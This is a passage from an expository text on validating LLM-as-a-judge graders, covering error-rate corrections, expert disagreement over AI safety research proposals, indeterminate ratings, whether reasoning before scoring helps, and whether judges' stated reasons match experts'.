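Validating a judge's comparisons therefore doesn't validate its scores. Similarly, the surface predictors did poorly on MT-Bench when given one response at a time, but well when given two and able to compare their lengths. A team that plans to accept every answer scoring above 7 needs to validate the scores themselves, which a benchmark made of pairs doesn't do.

### Correcting the average

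Knowing a judge's error rates makes it possible to correct its average, but not its individual verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts Rogan and Gladen's 1978 formula for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

Let t be the true share of correct answers, a the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer, and b the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. The judge accepts some correct answers and, by mistake, some incorrect ones, so the share it accepts is

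s = t × a + (1 − t) × (1 − b).

Solving for t gives

t = (s + b − 1) / (a + b − 1).

People label a small sample to estimate a and b, and the judge can then grade any number of further answers. In the table of 100 answers above, a is 75/80 = 0.9375, b is 5/20 = 0.25, and the judge accepted 90%. The formula gives 0.15 / 0.1875 = 0.80, which is the share that people called good.

With a judge this bad, the correction is too sensitive to small errors to be useful. If the judge accepted 92% of a new batch instead of 90%, the estimated accuracy would rise from 80% to 91%, because dividing by 0.1875 multiplies every error by more than five. The formula works better for a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, an example from Lee and colleagues. Without the correction, this judge's acceptance rate overstates the accuracy of any model whose true accuracy is below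 75% and understates it for any model above that. It also shrinks a real difference of ten points between models to six.

The human sample doesn't have to be enormous. In Lee and colleagues' example with this judge, about 200 labelled answers narrow the 95% interval to ten points, however many answers the judge grades. This case is easy because the judge accepts 30% of the answers, as it would if every answer were wrong, so the estimated accuracy is zero and the interval can't extend below it. By the same formula, an interval of that width for a model that is right half the time would take about 650 labels, divided equally between correct and incorrect answers.

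The correction recovers what the human labelers would have said, so it keeps any mistake they share. It also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the labelled sample and on the answers being evaluated, though the share of correct answers can differ between the two. The legal answers suggest that this assumption may fail when the sample contains human writing and the test contains AI writing.

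A judge's error rates may also differ between two models. Suppose that model A is right 60% of the time and model B 55%, and that the judge accepts 90% of correct answers from either. B writes more persuasively, so the judge accepts half of its wrong answers but only 30% of A's. The judge then accepts 66% of A's answers and 72% of B's, which puts the worse model six points ahead. Correcting both scores with error rates estimated from A's answers would widen B's lead to ten points. To rank the models correctly, someone has to label a sample of answers from each and estimate the judge's error rates separately.

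## What does agreement show when experts disagree?

Estimating a judge's error rate requires labels that somebody treats as correct. This causes little trouble for arithmetic, but experienced researchers often disagree about which of two research plans is better, and then it is unclear what counts as an error.

### How ten researchers rated 135 proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Their test treats experienced researchers' preferences as correct, so they first had to find preferences that other researchers shared.

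The team started with 93 proposals that professional researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 read these and suggested questions that might have motivated them. The team discarded some questions and added others, which left 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 new proposals for each question in batches of four, and an Opus 4.6 grader kept the best of each batch. An AI agent picked three of the 20 left for each question, looking for variety and resemblance to the human-written proposals.

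This filtering may have made the test harder for models. The grader had already removed the proposals that looked weak to Opus 4.6, so the remaining differences in quality were more likely to be ones that Opus 4.6, and perhaps similar models, would miss.

Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the results. Four of them scored the three proposals for each question from 1 (a typical language model's idea) to 5 (worthy of a full-time researcher), and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each researcher could revise their scores. Because the pairs talked separately, Baig and colleagues could check one pair's preferences against those of people who hadn't heard its discussion.

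| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

In Baig and colleagues' study, discussion and confidence filtering together raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Without the filtering, agreement fell slightly after discussion. It rose only on judgements where researchers were strongly confident. The 68% is also based on only about 60 comparisons.

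Even so, the discussions probably did more than average out two opinions. When Baig and colleagues averaged a confident researcher's first scores with the partner's, agreement with the other pair was only 57%. Persuasion can't explain the higher agreement after discussion, because the other pair took no part in it. Perhaps the discussions drew attention to real strengths and weaknesses, or perhaps they led people back to opinions common in a small field. All ten researchers came from just two organizations.

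Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs. Both proposals answered the same question in 18 of these pairs and different questions in the other 74. The researcher's preference became the gold label.

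Baig and colleagues then estimated how often another researcher would favour the labelled winner. For each proposal, they drew a score from someone in the other discussion pair. The labelled winner had the higher score in 77% of cases, excluding ties. The two scores often came from different people, who may use the scale differently. Agreement was 83% on the 50 proposal pairs where the same outside researcher had scored both proposals. The 77% estimate also depends on which pairs Baig and colleagues dropped to enforce the limit, and random alternatives gave 70% to 82%.

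Many of these labels are still open to dispute. On 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the outside ratings favoured the proposal labelled as worse. One researcher supplied 38 of the labels, so a model's score depends heavily on how well it matches that person's taste.

### What a score of 60% amounts to

The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the gold label on 60% of pairs. Guessing would match half of them on average, with a standard error of

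√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) = 0.052.

Fable 5 was therefore 0.10 / 0.052 = 1.9 standard errors above chance, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. It was also the best of 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the top one would do this well about half the time. The average score was 52%. Because the 92 pairs reuse only 50 proposals, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

The ranking of models also depends on the prompt. The main prompt asked each model to predict a particular researcher's preference. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own opinion instead, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, and the much smaller Haiku 4.5 from 56% to 62%.

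Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 wasn't guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% in a version where it scored one proposal at a time. It also reached 69% on the 74 pairs from different questions, which is 3.3 standard errors above chance, but that was when the prompt included the questions. Without them, it scored 61%.

On the 18 pairs that shared a question, seeing the question seems to have lowered the models' scores. Fable 5 scored 31% with the question and 47% without it. Hiding the question improved the scores of five leading models by an average of 17 points on these pairs, or about three pairs out of 18. Both the researchers and the models had instructions to ignore how well a proposal answered the question, but the models' explanations often relied on this.

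Later models did no better. Nine of the 19 came out after Fable 5, and they scored between 46% and 59%.

Some readers of the results objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time, and the objection seems right. The researchers had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal in total. The models couldn't search the web and, at least in Fable 5's case, wrote little before answering. They also worked alone, but were compared with researchers who had discussed the proposals and whose agreement had been close to chance before they talked. The 77% describes how well people anticipate one another's fairly quick opinions. A week's study of each proposal might have changed both the researchers' figure and the models'.

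Low agreement can also make two systems look equal. In a separate exercise without discussion or confidence ratings, Baig and colleagues had researchers compare AI-written proposals with paraphrased human ones. The AI-written proposals won about half the time, but the raters agreed with one another only about half the time. The result therefore doesn't show that the two were equally good, because mostly random choices produce a win rate near 50% even when one side is better. Baig and colleagues drew no conclusion about quality from it.

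### When more than one rating is defensible

A gold label also doesn't show whether a rater was sure of the answer or could just as easily have given another. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call a rating task indeterminate when an item can have several correct ratings. They distinguish a forced choice, where the rater must pick one answer, from a response set, where the rater marks every answer that seems reasonable.

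Suppose ten experts say whether a research proposal is worth funding. Three think that only "yes" is defensible, three think that only "no" is, and four could defend either. If f is the share of those four who say "yes" when they have to choose, then the overall share of "yes" answers is

0.3 + 0.4 × f.

This can range from 30% to 70% without any expert changing their opinion of the proposal. If all four say "no" out of caution, the vote is seven to three against, and the gold label is "no".

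Now suppose a fund wants to shortlist every proposal that at least half of experts could defend funding. Seven of the ten experts could defend funding this one, so it belongs on the list. The fund tests two AI judges, one strict and one lenient, on 100 proposals. The experts' answers are clear on 60 of them, and the strict judge is right on 54 of those and the lenient judge on 57. The other 40 are like the proposal above, and the strict judge rejects 36 of them and the lenient judge 8.

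| Judge | Matches the gold label | Matches the fund's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90 of 100 | 58 of 100 |
| Lenient | 65 of 100 | 89 of 100 |

The strict judge would win on the usual test, even though it is much worse for the fund's purpose. Recounting the votes wouldn't reveal the problem, because the result would also be seven to three if seven experts firmly rejected the proposal. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters never make mistakes, forced choices can recover the response sets only when the options cover every combination a rater might accept. Here, adding the option "either is defensible" would be enough.

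Guerdan and colleagues also show how this could affect a real choice of judge, using online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Some raters had answered "not toxic" or "hard to say", and nobody had asked whether they would also have accepted "toxic", so the researchers tried different assumptions. If up to 20% of those raters would have accepted it, choosing the judge that best matched the majority label led to the best of the five judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 30%, this method still led to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that judge now made the same decision as the human raters on only 55% of comments, compared with 84% for Mistral Small. Their headline figure, that the usual method can choose a judge that performs 34% worse, comes from this comparison.

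That figure shows how much can depend on something nobody measured, but it is little evidence in favour of Mistral Small. The model matched people on 6% of comments when Guerdan and colleagues assumed that none of those raters would accept "toxic", and on all of them when they assumed that 40% would. This suggests that the model called nearly every comment toxic and looked better as the standard moved closer to its answers.

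In their simulations, decisions to allow or remove an item based on one rating differed from the whole population's decision in 30% of cases. Collecting three ratings per item helped more than changing the agreement statistic. Offering raters a complete set of options worked about as well with one rating as an incomplete set did with three.

### Separating clear cases from disputed ones

If a test set mixes clear and disputed items, a single agreement figure doesn't describe agreement on either kind. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three sets of human ratings from software engineering, covering code summaries, code readability and commit messages (programmers' notes describing a change). Six raters had an overall agreement of 0.69 (Krippendorff's alpha) on how well commit messages explain the reason for a change. They were unanimous on 21% of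 messages, but their agreement was only 0.40 on the most disputed half.

GPT-4 seemed to have only a small advantage over people on that disputed half. Its agreement with the median human rating was 0.63, compared with the raters' 0.40 with one another, but a median is easier to match than an individual's rating because much of the individual variation cancels out. When He and colleagues compared each rater with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant. GPT-4 still had a small advantage when it was compared directly with individual raters.

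Selecting disputed items also makes comparisons between raters misleading. If a researcher calls a summary disputed because two people rated it 1 and 5, those two will necessarily show poor agreement on such summaries. A third person, whose rating played no part in the selection, will often fall between them and appear to be a better judge than either.

He and colleagues tested this with code summaries, where GPT-4-turbo had a large lead over people on disputed items. They put a human rater in the judge's place and used the other two raters to decide which summaries were disputed. That rater led the other humans by 0.48 on Java summaries and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. GPT-4-turbo's original lead is therefore no evidence that it handles disputed cases better than a person would.

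The same caution applies to unanimous items, where AI judges compare badly with humans partly because the researchers selected items on which the human raters agreed perfectly. When He and colleagues selected commit messages without using the ratings of the person being compared, human agreement fell from 1 to 0.93 on describing the change and 0.76 on explaining it. GPT-4 was still significantly worse. Over all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the human comparison, although the difference was tiny for explaining a change and not statistically significant for readability. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better.

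He and colleagues propose a single score that gives more weight to items on which people agree. An item's weight is the average distance between a random rating and the human ratings, minus the average distance between the human ratings themselves, with negative values set to zero. On a five-point scale where all ratings are equally common, three ratings of 5 get a weight of 2.0, ratings of 4, 4 and 3 get 0.67, and ratings of 1, 3 and 5 get zero. This weighting is sensible if disagreement is only noise, but if raters disagree because they have different needs, the score leaves out the cases where a user most needs to know whose needs the judge's ratings reflect.

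### What the disagreement might be about

One view is that one proposal really is better and people make mistakes in finding it. Suppose each researcher independently picks the better one with probability q. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

Agreement of 77% gives a q of 0.87. A perfect judge would score only 87% on the benchmark, because the other 13% of labels would be wrong. Fable 5's score of 60% would mean it picked the better proposal about 64% of the time. On this view, a grade can justify the conclusion that one proposal is better, and a grader could in principle be more accurate than the people who test it. But the calculation assumes that researchers make mistakes independently, and they may favour the same fashionable topics, just as the law professors may all have favoured long answers.

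Some of the disagreement in Baig and colleagues' study looks like error. They used Fable 5 to classify the causes of 129 disagreements from transcripts of the discussions. One researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of cases, both found the text confusing in 6%, and one didn't know about relevant earlier work in 9%. More care would resolve many of these cases. In another 23%, the researchers disagreed about what would happen, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. These questions may also have right answers, but more careful reading won't resolve the disagreement if nobody knows the answers yet.

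Another view is that quality is partly relative to a person or purpose. In 21% of the disagreements, the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of finishing the project, or combined them differently. One researcher preferred a proposal because it was a simple first step, while the partner thought it lacked novelty. They kept their different rankings after talking it over, and neither had obviously made a mistake.

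The models' errors may be partly of this kind. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The answers correlated with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with the models' own overall preferences, except for a weak negative correlation for Opus 5. So the models could apparently recognize something associated with the researchers' choices but gave it little weight. Opus 4.8 would probably have matched more of the researchers' choices by always picking the proposal it considered more novel.

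If quality is relative in this way, a grade can justify a conclusion such as "this is the better proposal for a fund that values novelty". A grader can be reliable about that, and testers can check by comparing its grades with the judgements of people who share the fund's priorities. Calling a proposal simply "better" leaves out whose priorities count. Even so, not all preferences are equally good, since a proposal that unknowingly repeats published work is a poor choice for almost any fund.

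A more cautious view treats expert consensus as the best available evidence of quality, but not as the same thing as quality. Baig and colleagues take roughly this position when they call agreement with researchers a proxy for research judgement. On this view, a grade supports the conclusion that experts would probably prefer this proposal. Concluding that the proposal is better requires a separate reason to trust the experts.

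This last view fits the evidence best, because the transcripts contain mistakes, unsettled predictions and differences in priorities. On this view, a grader that matches 60% of the labels gives hardly any reason to expect that researchers would agree with its verdict on a particular pair, and even less reason to think that the verdict is correct.

### Research plans and conceptual arguments

One way to find out whether to trust experts' judgements of research plans is to carry out the plans. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures research skill by results instead of raters' opinions. A model receives a research problem, designs experiments, and draws conclusions from the results, while a separate AI agent writes the code. Sherburn compared 20 models with the best human attempt on each of eight tasks. To reach the same score, the human experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing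 for experiments as the best model, Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

These results don't contradict the poor scores on the benchmark of proposals, because designing experiments for a given problem differs from choosing a problem worth solving, and Baig and colleagues didn't test Opus 5.5. But low agreement with researchers doesn't show that models have poor research judgement in general, since at least one model has done better than experts on questions where answers can be checked against results.

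Results are an imperfect standard for choosing between plans, however. They arrive months later, a good plan can fail through bad luck, and usually nobody carries out the rejected plan for comparison. Some substitutes are available sooner but measure something else. *TastyBench*, a 2025 project by Parv Mahajan and two collaborators, used how quickly papers gained citations. Leading models of the time predicted this badly, but the project's creators suspected that citations were a flawed measure of research quality.

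There may be no experiment that can test a conceptual argument, such as one about how very capable future AI systems would behave. Baig and colleagues point to a dataset by Emery Cooper and others that relies on expert ratings for this reason. However, arguments can be easier to check than plans in one respect, because a person who finds a flaw can show it to everyone else. Suppose nine experts rate an argument highly and a tenth finds a counterexample, which the nine accept as soon as they see it. The majority's original rating was wrong, and a test based on it would have penalized a judge for agreeing with the tenth expert. Ratings of arguments are therefore better evidence when experts give them after seeing one another's objections.

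## Do graders judge better when they reason first?

Graders that reason before scoring often judge better on fixed test sets, especially in mathematics. Finding a flaw in an argument usually takes several steps, and a grader that gives only a verdict has to do all its checking in one pass through the network. Reasoning first gives it room for more steps, which should improve its judgement. But in some settings a written explanation lowers accuracy, partly for arithmetic reasons.

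### What a single explanation throws away

In their study of score distributions, Wang and colleagues had four AI judges score answers with and without writing a brief explanation first. They compared the two methods for each judge on MT-Bench and the four parts of RewardBench, scoring answers both individually and in pairs, for a total of 40 comparisons. When they used the expected score, which is the mean of the judge's score distribution, judges were more accurate without the explanation in 30 of the 40.

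Suppose, for instance, that answer A contains an unusually good example and answer B contains a misleading sentence, both easy to miss. For each answer, the judge has a 60% chance of missing the feature in its explanation and giving a 7. If it mentions the good example, it gives A a 9, and if it mentions the misleading sentence, it gives B a 4.

A judge that scores directly can spread its probability over both possibilities. The expected scores are then

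A: 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.8

B: 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.8

and A wins. A judge that first writes its likeliest explanation misses both features and gives both answers a 7. The result is a tie, which the benchmark counts as half a correct answer. The network had some information that A was better, but settling on one explanation discarded it.

Sampling many explanations and averaging their scores, much as Liu and colleagues do with critiques, would recover the 7.8 and the 5.8. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, and they tried only one reasoning prompt per setting, so their result is evidence against using a single short explanation, not against reasoning in general.

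If explanations lower accuracy by narrowing the spread of a judge's score distribution, dropping them should help more when evaluators use the distribution's mean than when they use only the most likely score. This matches the results when judges scored RewardBench answers one at a time. Dropping the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean, but only 1.4 points with the most likely score.

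The pattern reversed when small judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring them. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, in each case using the judge's probabilities.

| Judge | Scoring one answer: with explanation | Without | Choosing between two: with explanation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7% | 79.3% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
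| Mistral-7B | 63.8% | 72.1% | 63.9% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6% | 75.2% | 69.7% | 48.8% |

On MT-Bench, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy fell from 75% to 33% when it didn't write an explanation first. That is far worse than guessing, so it was systematically choosing the answer that people had rejected. Asking the small judges to score both answers in one prompt removed much of the problem, perhaps because the two scores serve as an intermediate step. Omitting the explanation changed the accuracy of GPT-4o, by far the strongest of the four judges, by less than two points in either format.

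### When there is something to work out

The example with A and B assumes that the network can detect both features in a single pass. Suppose instead that B's fault is a wrong sum that looks right until someone redoes it. A judge that scored B directly would put nearly all its probability on 7, and only a judge that redid the sum would give B a 3.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small models from the Qwen 3 family, which can run with or without a "thinking" passage before the answer. The models judged pairs of responses from RewardBench in both orders. Thinking raised the average accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model from 79% to 90%. It added only a point on ordinary chat, where the model scored 95% without it. Accuracy rose from 60% to 79% on chat comparisons chosen for their difficulty, and from 77% to 96% on mathematics and code.

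Wang and colleagues' results agree with this where the two studies' set-ups are most alike. On that same part, a brief explanation raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 65% to 78% when it had to choose between two answers, but lowered it from 82% to 70% when it scored answers one at a time. Another difference is that Qwen 3's training prepares it to work through a problem before answering, while Wang and colleagues asked ordinary models for a short justification.

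Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain from thinking. When the 4-billion-parameter model didn't think first, combining its repeated verdicts tripled the computation and added about one point. Showing it seven worked examples took eight times as much computation and added 4.5 points. Thinking added 10.5 points with less than twice the original computation, presumably because each step could use the result of the one before.

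Reasoning helped much less when the judge lacked ability or a standard to apply. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on the difficult chat comparisons and on safety even when it reasoned. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's safety score by less than four points, from about 84% to 88%, while a rubric without reasoning raised it to 95%. The rubric specified which refusals the testers regard as correct, which a judge can't work out by reasoning alone.

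### Close calls

In reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling, a grader often has to distinguish between answers that one model wrote to the same prompt. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a test suite that includes such cases. It has 650 questions, each with an easy set and a hard set of six answers. Six models of very different ability wrote the easy set, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers in the hard set. A judge compares all 15 pairs in a set in both orders. Its instability is the share of pairs for which swapping the order changes the verdict.

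Thirteen judges took the test twice, first writing an explanation before each verdict and then giving only the verdict. On the easy sets, removing the explanation made ten of the 13 less consistent. On the hard sets, it made seven less consistent and six more consistent. Qwen3-30B's instability rose from 41% to 65%, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 47% to 35%.

Feng and colleagues' figures only loosely support their conclusion that weak judges need explanations and some strong ones don't. Without explanations, GPT-4o-mini, one of the least consistent judges in the test, improved from 50% to 42% (lower is better). The small Qwen3-4B hardly changed, while the much larger Qwen3-30B worsened more than any other judge.

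Here too, greater consistency doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy, since DeepSeek-V3 might have become steadier just by declaring more ties. Feng and colleagues report that less stable judges tend to make more errors on RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between instability and error rate across the 13 judges. But this comparison between judges doesn't show that a single judge becomes more accurate when a change of prompt makes it steadier.

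Another of their experiments suggests why explanations don't always make a judge more consistent. A judge can apply different criteria in each explanation, perhaps rewarding brevity in one pair and detail in the next. When judges wrote one set of criteria per question and reused it for every pair, instability fell by 16%. Raising the reasoning effort of the model gpt-oss-120b also helped, but only slightly.

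### Reasoning first, then a number

A reasoning grader usually prints its score as text, and that score can be a poor summary of the reasoning before it. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning grader to write an evaluation and then print scores. They also trained a scalar model to read the same evaluation and output its own numerical scores. The scalar model ranked the answers markedly better. Since both models used the same reasoning, the result favours a different way of producing the score and is not evidence against reasoning.

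Their hybrid, LatentRM, trains the writer and the scorer together. Let x be the prompt and its candidate responses, y the correct ranking in the training data, and z a written evaluation. Training maximizes the average, over evaluations that the writer might produce, of

log p(y | x, z),

where p is the probability that the scorer gives to the correct ranking after reading the evaluation. If one evaluation leads the scorer to give that ranking a probability of 0.8 and another leads to 0.5, they earn −0.22 and −0.69, and training makes evaluations like the first more likely. The writer earns nothing for printing the right scores itself.

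The table compares five graders built on the same 4-billion-parameter model. The first column of results gives Kendall's tau, the share of pairs a grader orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. Without ties, a tau of 0.67 means about 84% of pairs are in the right order. The other two columns give accuracy on benchmarks unlike the training data.

| Grader | Familiar data (tau) | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
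|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, no reasoning | 0.673 | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Reasoning, prompted only | 0.497 | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| Reasoning, trained | 0.588 | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| Hybrid, parts trained for separate goals | 0.706 | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8% | 72.1% |

The plain scalar model did better than either reasoning grader on familiar data and worse on RM-Bench. Most of the gap between it and the trained reasoning grader on RM-Bench came from mathematics, where the scalar model scored 71% and the reasoning grader 91%. Their scores on chat, code and safety were within about three points. On PPE Correctness, the trained reasoning grader again did better in mathematics, but it scored 52% on judging whether responses had followed instructions, compared with 64% for the scalar model.

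The scalar model also relied more on style. On the hard portion of RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more attractive style, the scalar model scored 62%, the trained reasoning grader 76% and LatentRM 81%. Lee and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the small differences between the two hybrids may be noise. Both hybrids lead the other graders by more on familiar data and PPE Correctness than on RM-Bench.

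The results of a benchmark of stylistic preferences could easily be mistaken for further evidence that scalar models beat reasoning graders. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) compared trained reward models with general language models on 1,097 tasks. Each task has four responses in different styles and a set of prompts that each suit one response, such as a request for a legal definition or for an explanation that teenagers will follow. The best trained scalar model chose the more suitable of two responses 70.0% of the time, and the far larger Qwen3-235B did so 69.8% of the time. When Zhou and Li reworded the prompts, the scalar model kept the same ranking of all four responses in 58% of cases, compared with 16% for Qwen3-235B.

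But none of these graders wrote any reasoning. The general models were instructed to output only a number, a ranking, or "YES" or "NO", so the comparison concerns training and the form of the verdict. (Part of the 16% may also reflect the order in which the responses appeared, because the researchers shuffled them before asking for a ranking.) The form made a large difference for one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It reached 67% when Zhou and Li used its probability of answering "YES" to whether a response was good, but only 44% when it printed a whole number from 1 to 10. Whole numbers often tie, and the benchmark counts a tie as an error. Comparing a grader that has a continuous score with one that prints a whole number can therefore produce a large gap unrelated to reasoning.

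### Judging stories

Working in steps helps a grader judge mathematics, but it may not help with fiction. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt, and treated the story with clearly more upvotes as the better one. They chose pairs in which the winner was posted later, so that extra time to collect votes couldn't explain its lead, and balanced the set so that longer stories won half the time. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

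A model trained to reason before choosing matched the votes on 72% of test pairs. This was worse than an ordinary reward model and a language model trained to output only "A" or "B", which both matched the votes on about 78%. With nearly 2,500 pairs, a six-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training, also explained its reasoning first and reached 73%.

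Fein and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning adds noise to judgements of narrative. The result resembles Wilson and Schooler's jam study, in which students who listed their reasons agreed less with the experts. But the reasoning model was trained on explanations written by GPT-4.1, which matched the votes on only 70% of pairs, and it may have picked up GPT-4.1's preferences from them. A fairer test would use a model that developed its own reasoning and was rewarded only for correct verdicts. Reasoning models also improved with size, reaching 74%, while models that only output a letter didn't improve.

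The 78% also measures a narrow skill. When Fein and colleagues used their reward model to rank stories written by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, people preferred its top choice to its bottom choice only 56% of the time. Verdict-only training may have taught the model what these Reddit users like in stories by people. Lee and colleagues' scalar model also did well on familiar data and worse elsewhere. Nobody tested the reasoning version on the generated stories, so it might have done better or worse.

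### Which graders should reason?

The evidence clearly favours reasoning first when a small model compares two solutions to a mathematics problem. When a small model scores ordinary answers one at a time, it often does better without writing a short explanation first, if developers use its expected score. Reasoning has smaller and less predictable effects on strong judges in everyday comparisons, so developers would have to test their own judge on their own task. When a verdict depends on the taste of a known group and thousands of that group's choices are available, a grader trained to give only a verdict is hard to beat.

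The last of these could change with stronger models. On Baig and colleagues' research proposals, where quality is partly a matter of taste, Fable 5 agreed with researchers more often when it reasoned for longer. This is only suggestive, but the opposite result, on stories, came from tests of much weaker models.

These figures all concern accuracy, but people often also want reasons they can inspect. A grader can provide either benefit without the other. If a judge explains its score only after giving it, the explanation can't have improved the score. It may still be useful to Ruth if it mentions the repealed statute in answer A, because she can look the statute up.

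A model can also reason without showing it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 normally work through a problem before they print an answer, so they probably still did most of that work when Feng and colleagues told them to give only a verdict. This may be why the models' instability on the hard sets changed by less than two points. Ruth would get nearly the same verdicts from such a judge, but without an explanation.

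LatentRM shows how the two benefits can conflict even when the reasoning is visible. Its scorer often ranked the responses correctly after the written evaluation had given the worse one a higher score. That is good for accuracy, but a person reading the evaluation could see 7 for B and 6 for A while the scorer's final grade, which the evaluation helped to produce, puts A first.

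## Are the stated reasons the ones that produced the verdict?

Written reasons make a verdict more trustworthy than a score alone only if they caused the verdict, show that it is correct, or show that the judge looks for the same things as experts. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Suppose an AI judge compares two legal memos and prefers B to A because B is shorter, although the client didn't ask for a short memo. The table shows three rationales the judge might write.

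| Stated reason | Caused the verdict? | Supports the verdict? | Matches what experts cite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is shorter. | Yes | No | No |
| A gives the wrong notice period. (This is true, but the experts missed it.) | No | Yes | No |
| A ignores the client's question about rent. (The experts thought so too, but A answers it on the last page.) | No | No | Yes |

Researchers call a rationale faithful if it reports what actually caused the verdict.

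### Do judges give the reasons that experts give?

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared AI judges' reasons with those of human experts. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compare two responses and explain their preference in their own words. They sampled 250 comparisons from each of its four domains and had GPT-5 split every explanation into single points, leaving out repetition and vague remarks. They kept only the comparisons with three to seven points. Each judge then had to list a fixed number of reasons, such as five, before giving its verdict.

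Another language model compared the two lists. It scored each pairing of a human reason with a judge's reason from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the judge cited the same fault with the same evidence. Each reason can count only once, so a broad remark such as "A ignores the instructions" can't earn credit for several human points. For one comparison, let S be the highest total that any such matching achieves and h the number of human reasons. Rationale consistency is the average of

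S / h

over all comparisons.

In one example, a user wanted advertisements for Tips, based on the idea of playing your game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. The human preference was for response B, for reasons that came down to four points:

- A leaves out the product name, Tips.
- A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements.
- A goes over 100 characters, while B stays under.
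- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

The OpenAI models o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3's explanation included three of the four points (the missing name, the broken limit and B's omission), so it scored 75%. o3-mini gave B credit for its emoji, its clear labels and describing its ads as under 100 characters, apparently without counting the characters. Its explanation matched none of the four points, so it scored 0%.

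The same example shows that a reason can match an expert's without supporting the verdict. o3 earned credit for mentioning B's omission, which counts against B. The user also didn't say whether the limit was in characters or words. Three of A's four ads exceed 100 characters if the hashtags count, but all four together come to only about 65 words. If the user meant words, o3 and the human expert gave the same mistaken reason.

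The best of the 19 models Wang and colleagues tested recovered only about 40% of the reasons humans gave. o3-mini agreed with the experts' choices about as often as o3 did, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Using a different model to match the reasons hardly changed the scores.

A score of 40% is weaker evidence against a judge than it seems, because a judge that lists five reasons can match at most five of an expert's seven, or 71%, and a second expert might not list the same points as the first. But rationale consistency is too generous in one way, because it doesn't penalize a judge for adding two false claims to three good points. *EnGRICH* (2026) penalizes extra reasons by using 2M / (a + h), where M is the total matching score, a is the number of reasons the judge gave and h is the number the expert gave. If the judge gives five reasons, the expert gives four and three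 match fully, rationale consistency is 75% but this measure gives 67%.

Wang and colleagues also tried to train judges to give better reasons. When they rewarded judges only for correct verdicts, rationale consistency fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. They then multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for matching the human reasons, which raised rationale consistency to 37%. On creative writing, which the training data didn't cover, this method raised rationale consistency only from 24% to 25%.

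Training on reasons also made the judges more accurate. The larger of two judges scored 82% on JudgeBench, compared with 76% after training on verdicts alone. Learning to look for the points that experts raise seems to help a judge find the better answer. But rationale consistency measures how closely a judge's reasons match human ones, and a judge could write the expected reasons after choosing on other grounds. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that conflicted with its own reasoning.

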